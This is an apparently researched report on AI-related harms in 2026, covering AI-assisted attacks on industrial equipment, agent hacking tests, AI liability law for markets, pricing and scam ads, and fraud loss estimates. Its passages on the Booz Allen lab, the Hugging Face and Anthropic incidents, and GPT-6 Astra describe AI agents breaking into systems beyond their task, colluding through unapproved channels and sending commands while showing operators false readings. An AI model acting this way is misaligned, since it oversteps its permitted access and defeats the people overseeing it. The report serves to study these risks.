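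The agencies think the attackers are probably exploring the equipment, testing their tools and preparing for later disruption. The advisory lists possible consequences, such as damaged machines and injured staff, but doesn't say that any have happened. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* goes further, saying in its headline that the malware is hitting US infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale".

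According to the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, the attackers have both read and changed data on controllers. Changing that data may let an attacker alter how a machine runs. The agencies also say that AI has "dramatically" cut the skill and time needed to write tools for such attacks, but they give no figure.

Other attacks did cause physical damage in 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that hackers in France tampered with supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires, but doesn't link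 that attack to AI either.

AI may have played some part that nobody has noticed, since a script does the same thing to a pump whether a person or a model wrote it. Investigators could describe Claude's role in Monterrey because they had the attacker's files. The public evidence so far supports the claim that attackers use AI to prepare attacks on equipment, but it includes no confirmed case in which AI's help led to physical damage.

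### Open doors

Attackers have often needed very little help to break into real systems. In November 2023, a group that the US government links to Iran took over a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to Hammer, the controller was reachable from the internet and still had its factory password. The operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. Officials later counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make in the US, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems.

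Two months after the Aliquippa attack, attackers guessed a password in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic security rules. Some had never changed their default passwords, and others let former employees keep their access. The inspected systems may not be typical of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, but many systems nationwide are small and have no IT staff.

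Hammer says that every confirmed cyber incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility came through a weakness of this sort, and that no cyberattack has yet blacked out the US grid. Skilled attackers working without today's AI did cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and about 230,000 customers lost electricity for up to six hours.

As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker can examine ten water systems a month, and 5% of all systems are easy to enter. The attacker gets into one every two months. With AI, the attacker might examine 1,000 a month and enter 50. If owners then fix nine in ten of the easy ones, the number falls to five. These old precautions still prevent 90% of the break-ins, but neglecting them would allow many more break-ins if attackers used AI this way.

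### Long attacks in a simulated network

A real intrusion takes many steps, and an early failure can end it. The UK AI Security Institute uses simulated networks to test how far AI models get in such attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two tests, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

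If each step has to succeed at the first attempt, small differences in reliability matter a great deal.

| Success rate per step | All 7 steps | All 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 3% |
| 95% | 70% | 19% |
| 99% | 93% | 72% |

This assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, which they aren't. An agent can also retry failed steps. If it succeeds 90% of the time and can retry each failed step once with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing the longer attack rises from 3% to 72%. Much of a defender's job is to make retries risky, for example by locking an account or alerting someone after the first failure.

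The institute found that performance rose *log-linearly* with the amount of computing the agent could use during the attack, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by about the same amount. If each tenfold increase added four steps, an agent that completed 10 steps for $10 would complete 14 for $100 and 18 for $1,000. Performance showed no sign of levelling off within the range tested, so a patient attacker with money could get further with the same model, although each extra step would cost more than the one before.

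These results measure ability under favourable conditions because, as AISI explains, its simulated networks contain weaknesses for the agent to find. A well-maintained real network may have no usable path from start to finish, while an attack on a poorly maintained one may take far fewer than 32 steps.

### A robot arm in Virginia

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, went further by using real equipment. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitated a factory, with controllers, a motor, operators' screens and a robot arm. Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that the company used two leading models, which it declined to name. The company told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them general directions, but no engineering documents.

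The models met the objective in all eight scenarios. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in one run the models went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. In another scenario, they took control of the robot arm and moved it.

The most worrying result involves the software that operators use to monitor and run the plant. It had open connections to 14 industrial devices, so whoever controlled it could reach all of them. According to Help Net Security, the model identified that it could send commands to the equipment while showing operators false readings. Staff can usually limit the damage from a fault by switching to manual control, as they did in Aliquippa, but only if they know something is wrong.

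The models met every objective, but not on every attempt. On one run a local setting stopped them from starting a motor remotely, and firewalls slowed them down or blocked some of their actions. They often found another way. A skilled engineer could have done much of the same work, but the models were again faster, since it would normally take several specialists days.

People also had to approve each exploit and each physical movement. Infocom reports that Booz Allen calls its findings preliminary and says the effect on a real plant would depend on its layout and mechanical safeguards. For example, a pressure valve that opens on its own when a tank gets too full works regardless of what the software does.

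Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes another of the company's reports, which concludes that a leading model can carry out an entire network intrusion without human direction. With that report, the company launched a product that lures AI attackers away from important systems, and said its countermeasures had cut the attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. It also wants the government to set enforceable deadlines for infrastructure owners to prove they are ready for AI attacks, which would presumably bring it customers. The robot arm did move, but independent researchers would need to repeat the tests before anyone could say how often such attacks succeed.

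### Plans without an attack

Frenos, another security company, tested a narrower ability in October 2026. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos gave ten models a description of an industrial target, the access they already had, the available actions and the goal. The models had to put the actions in an order that would work in a simulation.

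| Model | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The widely reported success rate of about 90% applies to only three of the ten models, and none of the other seven exceeded 37%. Frenos didn't name any of them, so outsiders can't check whether the low scorers lacked the ability or tended to refuse. Yeni Safak reports 16,980 tests in all, but most tested a single decision, and only 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan.

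Frenos separates the share of routes for which a model found a working plan at least once from the share of all its attempts that worked. If a model tries each of ten routes ten times and succeeds three times on every route, it has found a working plan for all ten routes, but only 30% of its attempts worked. An attacker who can rehearse in a copy of the plant would care mostly about the first number, while one who gets a single chance before the alarm goes off would care about the second.

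The models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. Yeni Safak also reports Frenos's own caution that the tests don't show AI can choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. In Monterrey, Claude did recognise a promising target by itself, but it didn't have the password it needed.

### Agents that broke in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack the company.

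The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers mattered less to them.

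On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches occurred during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

A test in a sealed environment suggests that the problem goes beyond mistakes in setting up experiments. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute gave it a simulated task with its filters against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside the task in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. A more capable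 model may finish more of the attacks it starts, so the gap doesn't prove that Astra is more inclined to start them. Astra might also have behaved differently with its filters on.

### Neither a malfunction nor a takeover

Engineers had failed to isolate the agents properly in these incidents, and Anthropic's case is fairly similar to the outages. A model told to break into a practice target will try to break into whatever it finds, and someone had left this one able to find real companies. The coding agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's data also had access it should not have had.

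The Hugging Face attack fits less well because OpenAI's agents were competent at what they were doing, while Knight Capital's forgotten code kept repeating one mistake. The agents used a channel that nobody had approved to share information and join one another's efforts to find something useful for the test. Engineers can close that channel, but an agent that looks for another way when blocked, as Booz Allen's models did, may find a different one.

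In METR's interpretation, the agents were trying to find out how a test worked, and their score didn't depend on Hugging Face's security. That aim is narrow, and the incident was not a takeover.

People who worry about AI takeover can fairly reply that they expected trouble to begin this way, with agents entering other systems to reach some limited goal. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so their hacking is unsurprising, and that an agent booking a hotel has much less reason to hack. The Hugging Face incident can't settle this disagreement, and evidence from agents doing ordinary work, with no instruction or reward for breaking into anything, would help much more.

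Even rare break-ins could matter in ordinary work because companies run so many agents. If agents broke into somebody else's system in one run out of 10,000, a company that made 100,000 runs would cause about ten break-ins. Testers who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

### Finding the flaws first

AI models that can find security flaws can also help owners fix them. In the final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. Hammer reports that they found 54 flaws the organisers planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about and fixed 11. The average task took 45 minutes and cost about $152.

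Anthropic started a larger effort with a group of technology companies in April 2026. According to the trade magazine POWER, its Claude Mythos Preview model had by then found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. These are the company's own figures, but a Linux maintainer who had been sceptical acknowledged that some AI-written fixes were good. AI can also speed up the search for intruders. Amazon Web Services says its system cut the time its engineers spend analysing activity logs from about six hours to seven minutes.

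Defenders have one clear advantage because a program's developer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user, while an attacker has to break into each target. But the fix protects only those who install it. POWER says a substation or power plant may have to wait months or years to install one, because an update can require a planned shutdown, help from the manufacturer and a regulator's approval.

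The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured shows roughly how risky such a delay is. If the best model finds a flaw in January, an open-weight model might find it between May and August. An owner who installs the fix in March is ahead of attackers who rely on open-weight models, but one who waits for next January's shutdown is exposed for at least five months. Publishing the fix can shorten the lag, because attackers can study what changed. Owners who can't update quickly can change a factory password or disconnect a controller from the internet, which would have kept the attackers out at Aliquippa.

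## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm?

Many laws depend on what a person meant, knew or agreed to, but software that learns from results can cause the losses those laws address without any such person. Whoever guessed the password in Muleshoe broke the law on purpose and is mainly hard to find, but when a firm's trading program learns to spoof, the firm is easy to identify and perhaps nobody there wanted to deceive anyone. Courts generally treat a program as its owner's tool, so a case against the firm usually depends on what its people meant, knew or agreed to.

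### Markets: purpose or effect

The US ban on spoofing in futures markets requires intent. The CFTC said in 2013 guidance that recklessness isn't enough for this offence, though a broader rule against manipulative schemes does cover reckless conduct. The law on shares is similar. One ban covers trades made to get others to buy or sell, and the general anti-fraud rule requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger too obvious to miss.

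If a firm ran the program that learned to spoof in Byrd's simulation, its engineers could truthfully say that they had asked only for profit. That defence would be much weaker if the firm let the program carry on after a compliance officer reported that it kept cancelling its large bids just after selling. The US approach therefore works better against firms that monitor their software than against firms that don't.

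The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The ban explicitly covers orders from trading algorithms. A regulator can fine a firm for this without proving intent, but the firm has a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Intent still matters for criminal charges. A person who spreads false information breaks the regulation only if they knew, or should have known, that it was false.

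A rule based on effects can catch honest firms. Market makers cancel most of their orders as prices move. If a market maker cancelled a large order it had wanted filled, as in some of the cases Cartea and colleagues counted, it would have a good defence in the US. In the EU it would have to argue that the order hadn't sent a false signal. That argument seems reasonable, but the firm could be less sure in advance that it would succeed.

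Neither law helps much with the flash crash, because the fund's program really was selling what it offered. Knight Capital's runaway server didn't involve manipulation either, but the SEC still fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls on the orders it sent to exchanges. The rule behind the fine requires brokers to have safeguards, so it applies equally well when nobody meant any harm.

### Prices: who agreed?

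The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and match prices without any agreement don't break it, even if drivers pay more. A practical reason is that a court can order companies to stop meeting in secret, but it can hardly order a station to ignore a price displayed across the road. EU law also covers looser "concerted practices", but these still require some contact between the firms, and the pricing programs in Calvano's experiment had no such contact.

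Competitors who agree to fix prices are liable even if software carries out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out the deal. Liability is harder to decide when competitors only share software. The same year that RealPage settled, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. By then the guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. The hotels also weren't pooling confidential data, unlike RealPage's customers, who allegedly were.

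The RealPage settlement limits the data RealPage can use, but because it is a settlement, it doesn't decide when using shared software amounts to an agreement. Two states have since changed their laws. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies to landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that collects data from several landlords and recommends prices. RealPage sued to block it, arguing that it restricts speech. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, and it bans coercing anyone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

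California's definition covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. Two shops might meet it if they ask the same language model for prices and each tells it what the other charges, but they wouldn't break the law without a conspiracy or coercion. Two ferry companies that each train their own program on public fares wouldn't meet the definition.

### Ads: whose words are they?

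Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person who loses money to a scam ad can sue the scammer, if the scammer can be found, but usually not the site that carried the ad. The protection doesn't cover content that the site was even partly responsible for creating or developing.

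Richard Seeborg, chief judge of a federal court in California, applied this test to Meta twice on 24 March 2026, in cases about pump-and-dump schemes in Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, a tool that uses generative AI to rewrite an advertiser's text and alter its images. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the ruling, which describes how a Reuters journalist tried the tool. He asked for an ad about earning 10% a week, and the tool produced that ad and others, one of which offered an escape from living "paycheck to paycheck" through a "proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral. Seeborg replied that the language might not exist without the scammers' inspiration but was still Meta's creation, and he let the case go ahead.

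The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* were financial professionals whose likenesses scammers had used in ads. They argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, but Judge Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had chosen the content. Mondaq's *How To Survive A Section 230 Defense* treats the two cases as a guide to what plaintiffs need to allege.

If other courts make the same distinction, Section 230 will protect platforms from liability for ad delivery, the part of the system that probably does the most to spread scams. Meta would be protected if a fake coat shop wrote its own ad and let Meta find the customers. Meta could reduce its legal risk by denying suspicious advertisers its AI writing tools, without changing who sees their ads.

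### When does a company know?

The investors in *Bouck* also accused Meta of aiding fraud, which requires actual knowledge of the fraud. One ad showed a well-known Bank of America strategist offering free stock tips on behalf of "AI Investment". The ad promoted possible daily returns of three to four times what US shares earn in an average year. Judge Seeborg thought even a quick look would arouse suspicion. Meta answered that its review relied heavily on software, and the judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software.

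Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) argues that, in this part of the ruling, the judge passed too quickly over when a machine "knows" something and whether automated review amounts to wilful blindness. That's a fair criticism, since software can approve an absurd ad without anything like a person's understanding of it. But Meta's systems also estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a fraud, according to the documents Reuters obtained. If Meta had a record rating an advertiser 80% likely to be a fraud and kept selling it ads, that would seem better evidence of knowledge than an absurd ad that no employee saw.

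The investors' success lasted less than three months. In June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a federal law that bars most state-law class actions over false statements about traded securities. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped to make the false statements, and that argument brought their claims under the securities law. The following month a federal judge dismissed two similar suits over nearly $30 million in losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. Investors could sue under federal securities law instead, but they would have to prove intent or recklessness. The bar on state-law class actions doesn't apply to claims over ordinary purchases, such as a coat that never arrived.

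*Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Suddeth* amended their complaint and Meta relied on Section 230 again. *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Again* (Price, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in August because its theory was "not entirely clear", but gave the plaintiffs one more chance to amend their complaint.

### Suing over the promise of safety

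Three newer suits rely on consumer protection law and mostly concern what Meta told its users. The Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit group, sued in Washington, D.C., in April 2026. Santa Clara County in California followed in May. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case.

Lennett (2026), in *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*, sets out the Federation's four claims: that Meta overstated its efforts against scams, didn't disclose policies that let known scam ads run, misled people about the scale of the fraud, and treated consumers unfairly by exposing them to it. The first three concern what Meta itself said or left out, so Meta could be liable for them even if it created none of the scams. D.C. law also covers unintentionally misleading statements.

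The Federation wants a court order against these practices, punitive damages, and the greater of $1,500 per violation or three times the actual loss. If each victim counted as one violation, someone who lost $60 would receive $1,500 and someone who lost $800 would receive $2,400. At $1,500 each, a court would have to find about 670,000 violations for damages to reach $1 billion, the most Meta expected to pay in fines, according to the leaked documents.

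Rhode Island also alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). One ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state is asking for penalties, refunds, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor.

Meta says the Federation's claims misrepresent its work. It told CBS News that in the previous year it had taken down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to criminal scam centres (*Meta failed to protect social media users from scam ads, lawsuit alleges*). It has also claimed immunity under Section 230. The Federation answered in July that Meta "might prefer" such sweeping immunity "but that is not the law", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

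In a separate federal appeal by users who lost money to fake ads, Meta argues that its terms of service never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta reads its promise of "appropriate action" as a warning that it might remove users' posts. Seeborg had accepted a similar argument in *Bouck*, finding that the terms described Meta's aims but did not bind it to any particular step.

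A recent ruling about Google suggests that suing over a promise of safety may not be enough to avoid Section 230. Users claimed that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while allowing cryptocurrency scam apps. A federal judge in California found that Section 230 barred those claims, though the users may amend them (Atkins, 2026, *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The ruling doesn't bind the courts in D.C. or Rhode Island. Courts have not yet decided whether Meta broke the law in any of the three consumer protection cases.

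### Asking for approval before the agent acts

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. They cover governance by a firm's board and the management of each AI system from design to retirement. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that FSB decisions create no legal obligations.

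Under the final version, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must get a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Infocom adds that the amount of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

Having a person approve every step an agent takes would be impractical. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft points out that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 steps. Checking those steps would take a person two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. The draft therefore favoured having people set an agent's limits, with other AI systems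 alerting those people when something goes wrong. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might miss the same mistakes.

TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the draft also suggested having one or two people approve payments above a threshold. If the threshold were $10,000 per payment, an agent could send $450,000 in 50 payments of $9,000 without anyone's approval. A limit on the daily total would prevent this.

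In June the FSB suggested adapting personnel controls so that firms treated agents as "synthetic employees". This partly made sense, because an agent, like an employee, needs an identity, limited access and a manager who answers for it. The FSB has since dropped the phrase and now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals unexpectedly. A new clerk told to close overdue accounts would probably ask before closing the bank's largest one, but an agent might not. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, so an approval rule that suits an agent now may not suit it a few months later.

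### What bank supervisors are asking

The US Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators are asking banks what limits they put on their AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Vesti.bg adds that the regulators are still gathering information and aren't imposing specific requirements. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, explains that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology changes so fast, but argues that banks still have to manage the risks.

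Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, now have a shared list of questions, documents and risk tiers. A bank can't safely ignore an examiner's question, even though it isn't a rule, because supervisors already have the power to order banks to correct unsafe practices.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has been more demanding. According to Vesti.bg, the ECB gave banks until the end of October 2026 to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled cyberattacks, including better backups. It also wants banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, so they can shut systems down and restart them in a controlled way.

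These measures concern a bank's own systems. In the bank run that Barr described, the agents belong to customers, and each may be doing what its owner asked. A bank could follow all 12 FSB practices and still face thousands of authorised withdrawals within ten minutes.

### The EU's rules for infrastructure

The EU AI Act sets binding duties for "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

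The company that supplies such a system will have to manage its risks throughout its life, test it for accuracy and resistance to attack, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The utility that uses it must assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days. Whether or not it intended any harm, a company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

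The Act covers fewer AI systems than the list of industries suggests. Its preamble describes a safety component as something that protects people, property or the infrastructure itself but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that monitors water pressure can qualify, while one used only for cybersecurity doesn't. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, and utilities often keep equipment for decades.

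Similar events in Europe would mostly fall outside these duties. The program that erased DynamoDB's address was conventional software. A general coding agent that deletes a live database isn't a safety component, and neither are the batteries that disconnected Virginia's data centres from the grid. Grid regulators are better placed to deal with the batteries.

### Losses that still fall on the victim

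An outage can leave people with no practical claim even when everyone agrees on the cause. Air passengers stranded by CrowdStrike's faulty update sued the company, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in 2025 because federal airline law overrode their state-law claims. CrowdStrike's contracts were with the businesses that used its software, and those businesses' customers had no say in the terms.

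Funds that all sell because they use the same model don't break market manipulation laws, since their orders are real. The Financial Stability Board asks each firm to manage its dependence on outside AI suppliers, including the risk that too much depends on a few of them. But a fund can't see how many of its rivals would get the same advice at the same time. A supervisor could collect that information from all the funds, but it would still need a reason to object to any one fund's legal trade.

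## How large are these harms, and how much of them is due to AI?

Anyone measuring the harm from AI has to work out how much of each loss AI caused. People may lose money through an AI system that they would have lost anyway, and AI may save them money elsewhere.

*Gross harm* is all the harm done through an AI system. *Marginal harm* is the part that would not have happened without the system. *Net harm* is the marginal harm minus the benefits.

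Suppose scams on a platform cost people $10 billion a year, and would cost them $7 billion if the platform had no automated ranking. Suppose also that AI fraud detection elsewhere saves people $2 billion a year. The gross harm is $10 billion, the marginal harm from ranking is $3 billion, and the net harm after subtracting the savings is $1 billion. Subtracting the savings from the gross harm instead would give $8 billion, most of which people would have lost without the ranking.

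A regulator who wants to restrict automated ranking should use the $3 billion figure, because banks would keep their fraud detection either way. The $1 billion figure is useful for judging AI as a whole, but it doesn't show that the people who lose money may not be the ones who save it.

The $7 billion is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe the same platform with and without ranking at the same time. It also depends on what the scammers would do instead. If they would have stolen $1 billion of the extra $3 billion on another site, the marginal harm to society is $2 billion and the net harm is zero.

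### What victims report

People filed just over a million complaints about internet crime with the FBI in 2025 and reported losing $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up $17.7 billion of the losses. The figures depend on what victims say, though analysts review complaints and try to remove duplicate losses.

The FTC's total for 2025 is $15.9 billion in reported scam losses. It comes from consumers' reports to the agency and to nearly 180 other sources, including companies and consumer groups, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. It includes offline fraud and covers mostly consumers, while the FBI's total covers online crime, including crime against businesses. Adding the two would count some losses twice because some victims report to both agencies.

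### Guessing at the rest

Most victims don't report fraud. The Consumer Federation of America, which is suing Meta over scam ads, estimates in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including unreported losses. *The Scam Economy* (2026) explains that the group divides the FBI's total by 0.14, which multiplies it by about 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that 14% of fraud victims had reported the fraud to the authorities.

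This assumes that the percentage of losses reported is the same in dollars as in cases. Suppose 90 victims lose $100 each and 10 lose $50,000 each, and that a tenth of the first group and half of the second report their losses. Those 14 reports are 14% of cases, but they cover $250,900 of the $509,000 lost. Dividing $250,900 by 0.14 gives about $1.8 million, three and a half times the actual loss. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that people may be more likely to report large losses, but argues that the assumption is justified.

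The group also calls its estimate conservative, which is hard to accept given the other surveys it cites. In a 2025 poll by the Pew Research Center, 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. That rate would cut the estimate to about $80 billion. An FTC survey found that only 2.6% reported to a government agency, a rate that would raise the estimate to about $800 billion. None of these surveys measured how many people complain to the FBI's centre, and someone who calls the local police may never contact it.

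The FTC has put the cost of fraud in 2024 as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review, well above the $119 billion that the Consumer Federation, an advocacy group, gives for the same year. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The true total is probably several times what people report, but the evidence doesn't support a single figure.

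### Which figures isolate AI?

The FBI's report for 2025 counts complaints related to AI separately, unlike its earlier figures. It lists 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may have been involved, which would make the figure too low. It could also be too high, because somebody who lost money to a fake "AI trading" app might mention AI even if the scammers never used it. A scammer who cloned a grandson's voice might also have succeeded with an ordinary phone call, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm AI added.

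Most of these complaints don't show whether ad ranking played a part. A person who pays for a coat that never arrives has no way of knowing why the platform showed them the ad, and no particular reason to mention AI.

| Figure | Amount | Method | Does it isolate AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, all internet crime, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Complaints | No |
| FBI, AI-related, 2025 | $893 million | Complaints that mention AI | Only roughly |
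| FTC, all fraud, 2025 | $15.9 billion | Consumer reports | No |
| FTC, all fraud, 2024 | Up to $195.9 billion | Adjusted for unreported losses | No |
| Consumer Federation, online scams and crimes, 2025 | $148.2 billion | FBI total × 7.1 | No |
| Consumer Federation, AI-enabled fraud, 2025 | $6.3 billion | Matches FBI's AI figure × 7.1 | Only roughly |

The $148.2 billion already includes the $6.3 billion in AI-enabled fraud. The Consumer Federation says this fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI applies its AI label to complaints that already appear under another type of crime.

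The growth in losses doesn't show how much AI contributed either. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and by between 21% and 33% in each year since. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the fastest recent growth came before most scammers could have used a good chatbot. Chatbots may still have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off. Cryptocurrency is another possible cause, since complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of that year's total.

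The FTC has the closest official figure for social media scams. People reported losing more than $2 billion in 2025 to schemes that began on these platforms, according to Hoodline's *Scam Surge Soaks Americans for $15.9 Billion as Feds Sound Alarm* (2026). PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that no other contact method led to larger losses. The lawsuit that Lennett describes gives a total of at least $2.7 billion for 2021 through 2023. These are gross figures that don't separate paid ads from fake profiles and private messages.

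### What incident databases count

Fraud statistics leave out harms that nobody reports as a crime, such as a wrongful arrest or a chatbot's dangerous advice. The AI Incident Database collects reports of such events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 109 incidents added from February to April 2026, and Atherton's next roundup lists 148 added from May to July. Part of this increase of more than a third may come from older cases, because some entries describe events from before the months when editors added them.

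MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to classify reports from the same database. The tool can help researchers see which kinds of harm appear most often, but it isn't an independent count. MIT has been comparing eight models with human experts to check whether the models classify incidents as consistently as the experts do.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that defines an incident much more broadly. It labelled job cuts at the bank Barclays an AI incident, and the AI-generated explanation for the label was that the cuts were linked to greater use of AI. It gave the same label to a report that technology companies were failing to use AI tools to detect child sexual abuse, even though part of the problem there was too little use of AI. The OECD says the monitor's information doesn't represent its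 official views.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw heavily on the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs point out in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) that this favours events that are new, emotional or deadly. A pricing program that adds two cents to a litre of petrol is unlikely to appear, even if it costs drivers millions. Changes in news coverage can also look like changes in harm. If journalists write about one AI failure in 100 this year and two in 100 next year, the count doubles even if the number of failures stays the same.

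### Why 1,600 incidents isn't a rate of harm

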